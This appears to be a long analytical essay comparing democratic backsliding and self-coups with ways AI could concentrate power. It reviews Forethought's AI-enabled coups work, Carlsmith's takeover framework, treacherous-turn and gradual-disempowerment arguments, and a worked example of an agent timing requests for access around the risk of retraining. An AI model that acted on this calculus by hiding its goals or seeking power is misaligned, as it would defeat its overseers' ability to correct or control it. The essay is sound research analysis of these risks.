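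They prove that the court will always approve a small enough claim, even in calm times, and will strike down a claim to full authority except in a severe emergency. The executive therefore never claims more than the court will approve, and eventually acquires full authority. The court is more reluctant to rule against her when doing so would halt her permanently, because it would give up all future flexibility. It behaves in much the same way when a rejection rules out only claims at least as large as the one it struck down.

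In the model, court packing also has a drawback. A judge who learns that someone friendlier to the executive will replace him becomes stricter, because he expects the executive's authority to grow faster after he leaves. An incumbent who announces plans to pack a court should therefore expect more resistance from its current judges, even if their replacements will resist less.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The executive always obeys the court, so the model excludes leaders who ignore judgments or send soldiers. The court must also believe that an emergency could be extreme enough to justify full authority. Finally, the model assumes that nobody can take back authority the court has allowed, which is often untrue. Peru's Congress, for example, gave Fujimori broad decree powers and then limited them shortly before he closed it. If opponents can reverse an incumbent's earlier gains,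 the gradual route is worth much less to him. The published version, *Executive absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2023), more cautiously describes the accumulation of authority as "often persistent".

### Voters who do not know what they elected

Voters can't easily tell an autocrat from an honest politician with an ambitious programme, because the same reform could help either. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025) model this uncertainty in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. As Grillo and colleagues describe it, the incumbent is either an "ideologue", who wants institutional reform only to carry out his policies, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants power for its own sake. Voters know how likely each type is, but not which one they have.

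After seeing the reform, voters decide whether to keep the incumbent. They accept reforms up to some limit, which is higher if they want a lot of policy change and lower if they think closet autocrats are common. In one equilibrium, ideologues and closet autocrats both propose the largest reform that voters will tolerate, so voters learn nothing from the proposal about which type they face. A country can then backslide even though its voters oppose authoritarian rule. Voters can protect themselves by setting a limit so strict that only an ideologue would respect it, but then they give up some of the policies they wanted. Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland clearly supported the model's implications.

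Suspicion can still build over several steps. Suppose voters think there is a 10 percent chance that the incumbent is an autocrat. An autocrat would certainly take each small step, and an ideologue would take it 80 percent of the time. One step raises that chance only to 12 percent, but ten separate steps raise it to 51 percent. Closing the legislature, which an ideologue might do one time in a hundred, would raise it from 10 to 92 percent immediately. Moving slowly therefore gives the incumbent time before voters are alarmed, and the outcome depends on whether he controls the courts and election bodies by then.

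### Starting with the worst

Grillo and Prato argue in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* that an incumbent can also gain support by starting with a drastic threat and then doing less. In their model, he first decides whether to challenge democratic norms, and then whether to carry the challenge through or retreat partway. Voters form their expectations between the two decisions, and they judge him partly by how the outcome compares with what they feared.

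Suppose voters expect an incumbent to go 90 percent of the way towards autocracy and he goes 35 percent. A voter who dislikes the breach suffers 35 percent of the harm but is relieved to be spared another 55. If she gives her relief more than about 64 percent of the weight she gives the harm, she ends up liking him more than if he had never tried. Some incumbents who would otherwise have respected the rules will then break them, and some who would have gone all the way will stop early. This works only if voters are unsure what the incumbent wants, which Grillo and Prato think is more common where parties are weak and leaders speak directly to the public.

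The examples are suggestive at best. In August 2019 Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, had Parliament suspended for five weeks before the deadline for leaving the European Union. His net approval fell from −7 percent in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court annulled the suspension, he said he would respect the ruling, and by the end of October his net approval had risen to +2. But he had also reached an exit deal with the European Union that month, and the court had forced his retreat.

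In Turkey, Erdoğan's party got the 2019 Istanbul mayoral election rerun, lost by a wider margin, and accepted the result. His net approval fell in April and recovered by September, as the theory predicts, but the fall came before the electoral council ordered the rerun in early May. The party's loss in the first vote might also explain the fall.

Chiopris and colleagues give an incumbent reasons to order his steps one way, while Grillo and Prato give him reasons to do the opposite. In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) tested the effect of order in a January 2024 survey of 4,234 American adults. Each respondent read about an invented governor of their own state who shared their policy views and, if they were partisans, their party. In the story, the governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in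 a recall election.

Some participants read about governors who began with mild breaches, such as barring election officials from accepting money from non-profit organisations, and worked up to a proposal to abolish a bipartisan election commission. Others read about the same six breaches in reverse or in no particular order. A control group read about six controversial decisions that broke no democratic principle.

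Respondents turned sooner against governors who began with severe breaches than against those who worked up to them, which supports starting small. But a scattered order protected governors about as well as a steady increase in severity, so an incumbent may not need a careful plan. Most respondents eventually voted to remove the governor, even though the governor agreed with them on policy. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, where Americans chose between candidates once, few were willing to vote against their own party. People seem to get evidence from several breaches in a row that they don't get from a single breach.

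Yeung's experiment does not quite test Grillo and Prato's argument, because their incumbent withdraws part of his original demand, while Yeung's governors kept adding new, milder breaches. More importantly, none of the six actions weakened the recall, so respondents always had a fair vote. A real incumbent would try to weaken the recall before taking those actions.

### Incumbents who expect to lose

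*Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2019) models an incumbent who starts with no unfair advantage in elections. Each time he subverts democracy, his chance of staying in office against the voters' wishes rises by an unpredictable amount, and it never falls. Voters can stop him early on, but if he accumulates enough advantage, their opposition hardly matters.

In this model, popular incumbents backslide because voters let them, which Luo and Przeworski call "populism". Under what they call "polarization", an unpopular incumbent backslides because he has no other way to stay in office. Voters expect him to cheat, so they oppose him whoever his challenger is, which gives him more reason to cheat. Democracy is safe when the rivals are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to voters. Luo and Przeworski add that citizens may have to let a more appealing incumbent gain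 some security in office, since one with no security has less reason to refrain from backsliding.

Rivals can also stop an incumbent, but only if voters believe them. In a 2021 model by Miller, which Grillo and colleagues also review, citizens cannot see whether the incumbent is subverting democracy. The opposition gets an imperfect signal and can call for protests, and it takes power if the protesters overthrow him. This tempts the opposition to raise false alarms, especially when it has little chance of winning an election. An incumbent who will be accused either way has less reason to respect democratic limits. Miller finds that power grabs are rarest when both sides have a reasonable chance of winning. A public that is quicker to protest can make power grabs more likely, because it makes false alarms more rewarding.

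Both models predict that an incumbent who expects to lose will subvert democracy, but they don't compare a sudden seizure with a gradual one. An incumbent who doesn't have time to complete a gradual seizure has more reason to attempt a sudden one. Howell and colleagues give another reason in an extension of their model, where rivals can win office and inherit whatever authority the incumbent has built up. If an incumbent is likely enough to lose, she may prefer legal limits on the office to leaving a stronger one to her opponent.

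Some evidence suggests that insecurity prompts incumbents to act. Democratic Audit's *When authoritarian leaders start feeling insecure, nobody wins* (2016) reports that backsliding was 58 percent more likely after elections in which the opposition improved on its earlier results. However, the finding concerns authoritarian regimes, and it covers both the rewriting of electoral rules, as in Burkina Faso after 2002, and outright coercion, as in Zimbabwe after 2000.

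### How well the cases fit

The theory would lead one to expect sudden seizures from incumbents who were about to lose office. Three of the six discussed earlier fit.

| Incumbent | Time left in his term | Threat to his position |
|---|---|---|
| Louis-Napoleon, 1851 | Five months | The constitution barred him from standing again |
| Serrano, 1993 | More than two years | Legislators threatened to impeach him |
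| Castillo, 2022 | More than three years | Congress was to vote on his removal that afternoon |
| Fujimori, 1992 | More than three years | No removal under way, but Congress had limited his decrees |
| Saied, 2021 | About three years | No removal under way |
| Yoon, 2024 | More than two years | The opposition was eight seats short of the number needed to impeach him |

Louis-Napoleon is the clearest example. Castillo probably had the votes to survive, so his case fits only if he believed he didn't. Legislators threatened Serrano partly to get more money out of him. The theory depends on the incumbent's own estimate of his chances, but observers tend to infer that estimate from his decision to act, which makes the explanation somewhat circular.

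Incumbents seem to take the sudden route when their time in office is running out and they have no lawful way to extend it. A term limit alone does not push them to do this. Menem, Ortega, Wade and Bukele all faced term limits and turned to judges. Louis-Napoleon closed the Assembly only after it had refused him two other ways of staying in office.

A different explanation fits all six cases. None of these presidents controlled the legislature, whereas Orbán, Chávez in 2004 and Bukele in 2021 had majorities that could pass whatever they needed. Without a majority, nearly every step risks defeat, and in the calculation above a high risk at each step makes the gradual route worse. The exceptions are leaders such as Correa, who had run no candidates for Congress and bypassed it with a referendum. Unlike Castillo and Yoon, he was popular enough to win one.

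Six cases are too few to distinguish these explanations. They are well-known, much-studied cases rather than a random sample, and even in a random sample, three out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. A list of self-coups also leaves out incumbents who faced the same pressure and didn't attempt one. Park Geun-hye and Dilma Rousseff faced removal by legislatures that had turned against them, and neither sent soldiers to stop the vote.

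## How could AI help an incumbent remove checks?

An incumbent has always needed other people to carry out his plans, and some of those people refuse. Peru's police chief would not enter Congress for Castillo, and a South Korean colonel told the troops behind him not to cross the bridge to the National Assembly. AI might let an incumbent do without such people by carrying out his plans itself. He would still hold the office and make the decisions.

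### Replacing the people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how this might work. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and this dependence spreads power through society. If AI systems could do these jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need their cooperation.

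An incumbent could acquire such systems openly. Suppose the armed forces are buying robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state commands the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to insist that the robots follow his orders. The supplier trains the robots to obey both him and the law, but nobody settles which comes first, because the army wants the robots quickly. In some situations they will then carry out an illegal order from him.

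In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson compares an incumbent with the head of an AI company. The company head would have to hide an AI system's loyalty to him from everyone who tested it, while a president can argue for such loyalty in public. Davidson thinks American law as written might allow a robot army that obeys only the president, although the framers clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military.

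The incumbent would not need to automate the whole army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side, so plotters have to make everyone expect them to win. Davidson thinks it would be enough if, during a constitutional crisis, 10 percent of an automated force obeyed the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing.

Human soldiers also differ from one another, so Yoon could not rely on all of them to obey. Units running the same software would probably all respond to an order in the same way. Davidson points out that the way an automated army is built determines whom it supports in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anyone has thought about it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that avoiding nuclear war has depended on human control, and asks whether military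 AI could allow the kind of disobedience that people have shown.

### Help with the gradual route

Forethought also expects AI to help with backsliding, even if soldiers remain human. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use these powers in full, and only against his opponents. Fujimori's government took Channel 2 from Baruch Ivcher by finding a weakness in his legal position. A similar search through the records of every critical broadcaster, donor and judge would once have required a very large number of clerks.

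Loyal AI systems could also replace officials who might refuse an order or leak it. Davidson and his colleagues worry most about institutions meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Guatemala's electoral board helped defeat Serrano by refusing to hold his elections.

A leader with better AI than his rivals would probably use it to find legal loopholes and plan steps that he could plausibly deny were attacks on democracy. If military officers all relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could have it tell them all at once to support a coup.

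In the earlier illustrative calculation, an incumbent who took ten steps, each with a 5 percent risk of failure, had about a 60 percent chance of gaining full power. If AI cut the risk at each step to 2 percent, his chance would rise to about 82 percent. Nobody has measured how far AI lowers the real risk.

### The Unitary Artificial Executive

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that an American president might gain much of this power without breaking the law. In the lecture, given at the University of Toledo and republished by the Institute for Law and AI, he describes five mechanisms.

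| Mechanism | What AI changes | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Constant AI-enabled attacks could make emergencies permanent | The constitution and many statutes grant the powers, and courts usually defer |
| Perfect enforcement | Software could detect every violation, so officials would no longer have to choose among cases | The president has a duty to see that the laws are carried out |
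| Information dominance | The government could send every citizen personalised messages at almost no cost | The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech |
| National security "black box" | Secret operations could finish within minutes, using systems that nobody can explain | Classification keeps out Congress and the courts |
| Control of the bureaucracy | A model of the president's preferences could check every official's decisions | The constitution gives executive power to a single president |

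Rozenshtein considers the last mechanism the most dramatic. Under the unitary executive theory, which now has strong support on the Supreme Court, the president must control everything the executive branch does. In practice no president can supervise nearly three million employees, who may delay an order, misread it, or not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could train an AI model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, then route every memo through it, in effect applying the president's views even to every wetlands permit.

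He points to an early step in this direction. In 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees, asking them among other things to accept downsizing or resign. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, used Meta's language model Llama 2 to sort the replies. It later used AI to judge whether employees' work was essential. These uses are far from controlling decisions, and they cannot make anyone obey. But such systems can help a president identify who is resisting, which makes refusal riskier.

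His argument about enforcement is less convincing as an account of aggrandizement, because software that punished every violation alike would punish the president's supporters too. An incumbent gains more if the software finds every violation and he chooses which to pursue, as Forethought expects. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) identifies a different danger in even-handed enforcement, which could make civil disobedience impossible and obstruct attempts to reform bad laws.

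The free speech argument also has a gap. Rozenshtein imagines a White House that floods social media during a scandal and persuades the platforms to bury news of congressional hearings. The doctrine he cites covers what the government itself says, but not the hiding of other people's speech.

Rozenshtein is less confident about remedies than about the problem. Congress could require its approval before the executive deploys powerful AI systems, or make emergencies lapse after 30 or 60 days, but a president can veto limits on his own power. He therefore wants judges and scholars to reconsider the theory itself, because civil servants' independence may help prevent tyranny.

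### What a review system can teach the next government

Governments that use AI to make decisions usually build a review process around it, with fixed criteria, thresholds and records. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a formal model to argue that such a process can constrain the government that builds it but also help a later government abuse power.

Suppose a new leader wants to turn a regulator against his opponents while appearing to follow the law. In a traditional agency, he has to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively and give consistent reasons, and any of them may leak. In an agency that relies on AI review, his staff can keep revising a draft until the system stops flagging it. They learn where the boundary lies between what passes and what gets flagged, and what works in one office often works in another. Peterson calls this boundary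 the "alignment surface", which here doesn't refer to whether an AI shares human goals.

The leader loses almost nothing when a draft is rejected, and learns from the rejection, whereas in the model by Howell and colleagues, a court's rejection of a claim permanently freezes the executive's authority.

Trying more drafts at more decision points raises the chance of finding one that weakens a check on power. Suppose one draft in a hundred would both pass review and do lasting damage to a check. Staff who try ten drafts at one decision point have about a 10 percent chance of finding such a draft. If they try ten at each of 20 decision points, the chance is about 87 percent. Limiting them to two drafts at each point would reduce it to about 33 percent.

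Standardising the review makes open abuse easier to detect, but it also makes the boundary easier to learn. In the main version of Peterson's model, quiet abuse succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs)). Here x is how much of the administration uses the system, s is how standardised the review is, μ₀ is the baseline vulnerability, and η falls as safeguards improve. The table sets μ₀ to 0 and ηx to 0.8, and uses invented figures for open abuse.

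| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Half (0.5) | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| Full (1) | 2% | 55% | 56% |

Some standardisation helps a great deal because it stops the most blatant abuses. Further standardisation prevents little additional open abuse but keeps making quiet abuse easier. Peterson also finds that a government that expands the system under pressure, for example during a budget crisis, may leave it too large and predictable for later governments to repair fully. They will fix part of it and stop when further rebuilding no longer seems worthwhile.

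One objection is that clearer rules leave fewer ambiguous cases to exploit. Peterson accepts that the danger disappears if standardisation removes ambiguity fast enough, and the paper has no data on how fast it does. Incumbents have also removed checks without AI, as Orbán did in Hungary with his lawyers' help. Peterson agrees that insiders can learn what gets approved under any standard procedure, but thinks AI spreads the same procedure across many more kinds of decision.

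Several safeguards follow from the model. A government can limit how many drafts its officials may test, keep the people who review decisions separate from those who carry them out, and make abusive decisions quick to reverse. Keeping good records for outside inspectors also helps, and in the model it always reduces the risk.

### How much of this needs better AI?

Forethought accepts that all the main risks it describes require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that loyal AI systems matter only once governments and armies depend on them. When AXRP asked Davidson for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, he said 10 percent, including coups by AI companies, and called the number "very made up".

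Rozenshtein, by contrast, thinks his mechanisms are possible with the tools of 2025 or the next few years. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems across political regimes, partly supports him. The features it found to help authoritarian government, such as centralised data and weak oversight, did not necessarily depend on accurate or advanced AI.

These claims are compatible because they concern different jobs. Replacing soldiers would take capable robots and an army willing to deploy them, but a government can use much simpler systems to monitor its employees or search records for grounds to prosecute an opponent. AI is therefore likely to help with executive aggrandizement before it makes self-coups easier.

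### Rivals with AI of their own

Opposition parties, courts and newspapers can use AI too, but Davidson argues that the incumbent may have better systems or control where AI systems run. An opposition party's AI can recommend a policy, but it has no legal authority to run a ministry, and nobody outside the armed forces can install it on military robots.

This answer works well for the executive branch but less well for legislatures and courts, which have authority of their own. Their staff could use AI to read hundreds of decrees and find a pattern that isn't visible in any single one. That would make it easier to recognize small steps as part of a power grab, though people would still need to expect others to join them before resisting. Forethought recommends sharing advanced planning tools with all political parties for this reason.

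### AI that refuses

AI could also strengthen checks on power if it refused unlawful orders. Forethought proposes that developers train AI systems to follow the law, that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that government AI never serve partisan interests. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers. Davidson gives the example of a robot that one company's system controls and another company's system can shut down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both.

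Current models do not reliably refuse to help people take power from others. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models with requests for such help, and they refused 23.6 percent on average. They refused 13.8 percent when the target was an individual and 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. But they also refused 20.3 percent of control requests that shifted no power. Some models refused almost nothing, so an incumbent could choose one of those. The test used single messages that did not say how the user meant to take power, and it switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to a plainly illegal order.

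An incumbent might also escape a developer's rules altogether. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have stopped the government from using Llama 2, because anyone can download and run it. Davidson and his co-authors admit that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but they think contract terms would be harder to remove because a government cannot change them alone.

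Requiring AI to follow the law would help most against a sudden breach, such as Yoon's ban on the National Assembly. It would do much less against formally valid steps, and an AI that deferred to a captured court would accept whatever that court allowed. Forethought suggests that AI could predict how judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, but admits that this is hard to define.

AI that follows rules too strictly could protect an incumbent. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), models declined to help in 75 percent of cases where a user wanted to get around an unjust or illegitimate rule. If an incumbent wrote such rules, these models would give his opponents little help in getting around them, while officials applying the rules would have no reason to ask for an exception.

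*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that AI would serve autocrats well. Authoritarian governments control people partly by threatening to punish them, and AI systems do not fear punishment, so "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. This gives an incumbent reason to hesitate before replacing his soldiers with AI. But it does little to protect his opponents if the systems do what he wants until he has removed the checks, or if he wrongly believes they will.

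## Would an AI with delegated authority take the gradual route?

An AI system could also gain power without a president behind it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent approve payments to suppliers of up to 1,000 dollars. Two years later the limit is a million dollars, the agent also chooses the suppliers, and no employee remembers how to do the job. The agent may have asked for each increase because it had a goal of its own and expected to need the money. Or the managers may have raised the limit each time because the agent was cheap and accurate, and it had no goal beyond paying invoices.

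The agent may have gained authority through a strategy of its own, as Orbán did, or through drift, as managers handed over more and more. Writers on AI risk often fail to distinguish the two, and the company's records might look much the same either way, but the remedies differ. A developer could stop the strategy by correcting the agent's goal, whereas drift would continue even if the agent were perfectly obedient.

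### Christiano's two endings

Both ideas appear in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Its first half describes people gradually losing control. Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly, so it will reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime. An automated police service might eventually do this by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in very profitable companies while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. Many people would sense that something had gone wrong, but a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that people had lost control.

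In the second half, Christiano describes systems that seek influence for their own ends. Training tries out many possible systems and keeps those that perform well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well in order to get it. At first such systems would make themselves useful and look as harmless as possible, for example by giving sensible policy advice so that more people consulted them. They would stop cooperating once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together, which Christiano expects to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. This route is gradual until the final break, like that of Louis-Napoleon, who spent two years making lawful appointments to prepare a coup that took one night.

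Christiano also allows for "bloodless revolutions", in which the AI systems stay within the law or rely on deception. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens. He doesn't claim to know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, and he considers any precise story of this kind very unlikely.

### What a misaligned AI would weigh

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks when trying to take over the world would be rational for an AI. The AI must be able to plan, must act on its plans, and must not drop them for some other priority. It must also care about results in the world far enough ahead for a takeover to be worth the trouble. An AI that wants only to fetch someone a coffee within five minutes, for example, gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer than that.

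These conditions are harder to meet on the gradual route. An AI that planned to gain authority over several years would need goals that lasted that long and would have to keep to the same plan across thousands of separate tasks. Carlsmith considers the argument that AIs would develop long-term goals a weak point in the classic case for AI risk, since training an AI to make money over the next year gives it a reason to care about that year, not the distant future.

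If an AI meets the conditions, Carlsmith compares its best takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best it can do without one. Five things matter: how much the AI values that alternative, how much it values the world after a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, its chance of success, and how bad failure would be. As a formula, the AI should try only if

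p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > B

where p is the chance of success, A the value of having taken over, I its dislike of the necessary steps, F the value of failing, and B the best benign alternative. The table uses invented values, and each row changes one thing from the first.

| Case | A | I | F | B | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Cooperation is worth more | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
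| The AI dislikes the steps, such as lying | 100 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 75% |
| Failure is worse | 100 | 0 | −100 | 60 | 80% |
| Takeover would damage the world it wants | 70 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 86% |

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, largely avoids these trade-offs by assuming that takeover is very easy and that the AI has many ways to do it. The risk of failure then hardly matters, so an AI that values control at 61 and cooperation at 60 should still attempt a takeover if its chance of success is 99 percent. Its objections to particular methods hardly matter either, since it can look for a route that avoids them. One of Bostrom's examples, an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has produced at least one paperclip, makes sense only if takeover has almost no downside for the AI.

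Once the chance falls to 90 percent, the same AI should cooperate. It might also find that it could win only by hacking or lying, which its developers may have trained it to avoid, or only by sharing power with other AI systems that want different things. More power would help almost anyone with almost any goal, but that doesn't mean they would try to seize it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* criticises mathematical results that others have used to argue that AI agents with many different goals would seek power.

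Carlsmith's point is weaker for later, stronger systems, because the classic argument would apply in full to any AI that could take over easily. He replies that the earlier, weaker systems matter too, because people could use their work to make later ones safe, for example by improving cybersecurity. He also argues that even if most possible motivations would favour takeover, this proves little if developers can select strongly enough among them, just as people can build working cars although most arrangements of car parts don't work. He considers it an open question whether developers can select that strongly. A reader who replied to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* pointed out that the usual worry is that developers may have to get the motivations right the first time they build an AI that is both inclined to attempt a takeover and likely to succeed.

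The framework also covers smaller acts, such as gaining resources or resisting shutdown, so it can be applied to the gradual route. Suppose an agent's present position is worth 60 to it, wider access would raise that to 63, and a refusal would lower it to 59. The agent would gain on average by asking for access if it had more than a 25 percent chance of getting it. A lawful request also doesn't require the agent to do anything it has learned to avoid. But if a refusal meant that its developers took the request as a sign of a bad goal and retrained it, leaving it with 0, it would need a chance above 95 percent. Small steps are attractive only while a refusal does little harm, as when Argentina's Supreme Court turned down Menem's bid for another term.

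### Gaining by trade

A capable AI might never need to seize power. Matthew Barnett, replying to Carlsmith, argued that taking power by unlawful or destructive means has drawbacks. An AI that was very good at useful work could become extremely rich by selling it. If AI systems came to own 99.9 percent of the world's wealth this way, a war for the last 0.1 percent might lose them more than it gained, especially if it destroyed factories and data centres.

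Barnett's argument requires that using force continue to bring heavy losses to the aggressor, but not that AI systems care about people. Conquest was profitable when most wealth came from land, and it could be again if the victor could copy its best workers and quickly rebuild what it had destroyed. The AI systems might also attack because they feared what people could still do with the remaining 0.1 percent. The argument is strongest when many AI systems and human institutions are roughly balanced, so that an aggressor would have to fight all of them.

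An AI with delegated authority manages someone else's money. The supplier agent's profits, for example, belong to the company, so the agent can use them for its own goals only if the company lets it or doesn't notice. The peaceful route of building up wealth therefore depends on whether the law lets AI systems own property, or on how closely owners watch the systems that manage their property. Wealth alone also wouldn't remove the checks on an AI. Lawful accumulation would resemble executive aggrandizement only if the AI used its money to change the rules, for example by lobbying to keep auditors out.

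### Waiting for the moment to win

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. When it is strong enough to overcome opposition, it acts without warning. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a dangerous AI that was waiting would also behave well.

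The risk of retraining makes this patience rational. In the supplier example, the agent should stop asking for wider access once a refusal could mean losing everything, and wait for an opportunity that is nearly certain to succeed. If developers corrected every AI that tried to gain a little more influence, the misaligned systems left in use would be those that had not tried.

However, an AI that waits risks removal, as a president does, because a company may replace it with a newer model that has different goals. It might therefore act early despite poor odds, like an incumbent whose term is running out. Waiting would also require it to hide its goals in every test and conversation, and to judge correctly when it had become strong enough to act. An AI of middling ability might do better by using whatever influence it already has. If it talks to millions of people a day, it could slightly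 favour its own values in each conversation, which would give it a good chance of changing a few minds rather than a tiny chance of ruling everyone.

The treacherous turn is also compatible with the gradual strategy. An AI could accept every increase in authority that people offered, ask for nothing that might look suspicious, and turn on them only at the end. To outside observers, the years before the turn would look like a gradual, unplanned transfer of authority.

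### Authority that nobody seized

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if no AI sought power. It says governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because all three need people's work. The paper argues that this need for work matters more than it seems, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

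In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of output goes to labour. Firms make coffee for people because people have wages to spend on it. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. A government that taxed AI companies would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens than states that have to tax them.

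People could lose control to AI without any manager or minister wanting it. A firm that has people check every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that acts at once. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have also said that this could happen through small decisions that each seem sensible. In Hungary, by contrast, Fidesz wrote the laws that kept it in power.

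The usual remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, it would replace their lost wages but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their influence shrinks. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AI may decide or own, but expect these to work only for a time, because the more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

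Christiano thought it unlikely that one powerful AI would take its makers by surprise, but the second ending he describes is a sudden collapse. The paper traces its subject partly to him, and is only half right when it says he argued that sudden disempowerment is unlikely.

### Would people react in time?

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* think it underrates people's ability to react. Shareholders, ministers and generals like having power. If an AI adviser told them that a new arrangement would leave them with none, most would reject it out of self-interest, without needing to coordinate. Such advice would be easy to get if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted. The critics therefore expect the gains to go to the people who own or command the AI systems. Power would then be concentrated among a few humans, as when an incumbent uses AI against his opponents, rather than lost by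 all humans.

States that live on oil revenue seem to support the critics, because their rulers have a great deal of influence even though their citizens may have little. But AI systems, unlike oil, can make decisions. A minister who relies on AI to draft laws, explain them and report on their effects may be in office without knowing what the ministry does. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist handing over decisions to lose out to those who don't, so a ruler who took good advice to resist might be replaced by one who ignored it.

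Reacting in time may also take more than a few wise people. If half the world's governments accepted a treaty to keep people in charge of armies, the governments that refused could still force the others to compete. Citizens don't always resist even when they understand what is happening, as Luo and Przeworski's model of popular incumbents suggests. But the gradual pace that makes drift hard to notice also gives people years to reverse it. The critics have the better argument against the claim that all humans would lose control to AI systems that worked as intended, but their argument is much less reassuring for people who own no shares and command nobody.

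In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say that an argument about drift has to prove separately that people transfer important decisions to AI, that they lose meaningful influence, and that they then lose every realistic way of getting it back. Evidence for the transfer is not evidence for the other two, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

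In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano imagined the last step as people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

### What would count against each position

| Position | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes small lawful steps | Its goals last for years, refusals cost it little, and people rarely take back what they grant | Misaligned agents make no use of cheap, safe chances to widen their access |
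| It gains by trade | It can own or direct wealth, and force costs more than it gains | Capable agents break rules for resources they could have earned |
| It waits, then turns | It knows people are watching, hides its goals perfectly, and can tell when it will win | Misaligned systems keep exposing themselves in small failed attempts, even as they become more capable |
| Authority drifts to AI | Competition punishes human oversight, and handovers become irreversible | Firms and governments regularly take decisions back at modest cost |

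Drift is the easiest of these to check, because it leaves traces in public institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, the amount they spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. If these figures rose while people could still easily reverse the decisions, the theory would be much less convincing.

The treacherous turn is the hardest to check. A long record without incidents is consistent with it, but also with the AI systems being safe. Small failures are ambiguous too, since careless systems would expose themselves while careful ones stayed hidden. Christiano adds that if people promptly stopped every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act. Better evidence would come from agents that had a real chance to exceed their authority and good reason to think nobody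 was watching.

Drift would also make a takeover more attractive to a misaligned AI. In Carlsmith's terms, every decision people hand over raises the chance that a takeover would succeed, and every skill they lose makes a failed attempt less bad for the AI, because people would find it harder to manage without it. An AI that had good reason to cooperate when it could only approve small payments might have much less reason after its managers had given it authority over everything else.

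## How does an AI system differ from an elected incumbent?

Unlike an elected incumbent, an AI agent has no fixed term, legal office or voters. People can also inspect an AI system far more closely than they can a president. These differences make the gradual route harder for an AI than it was for Orbán. But an AI can run as many copies at once and take small steps faster than people can review them.

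### Tenure

A president normally serves until the next election, and removing him early usually takes a large majority or proof of a serious crime. A company can replace its supplier agent with another model at any time, perhaps because the other model is cheaper. The developer can also retrain the agent or stop offering it.

Expanding power gradually benefits an incumbent only if the incumbent keeps the power gained at each step. An AI agent that expects its owner to replace it in a few months gains little by obtaining wider access now, because its replacement will inherit that access.

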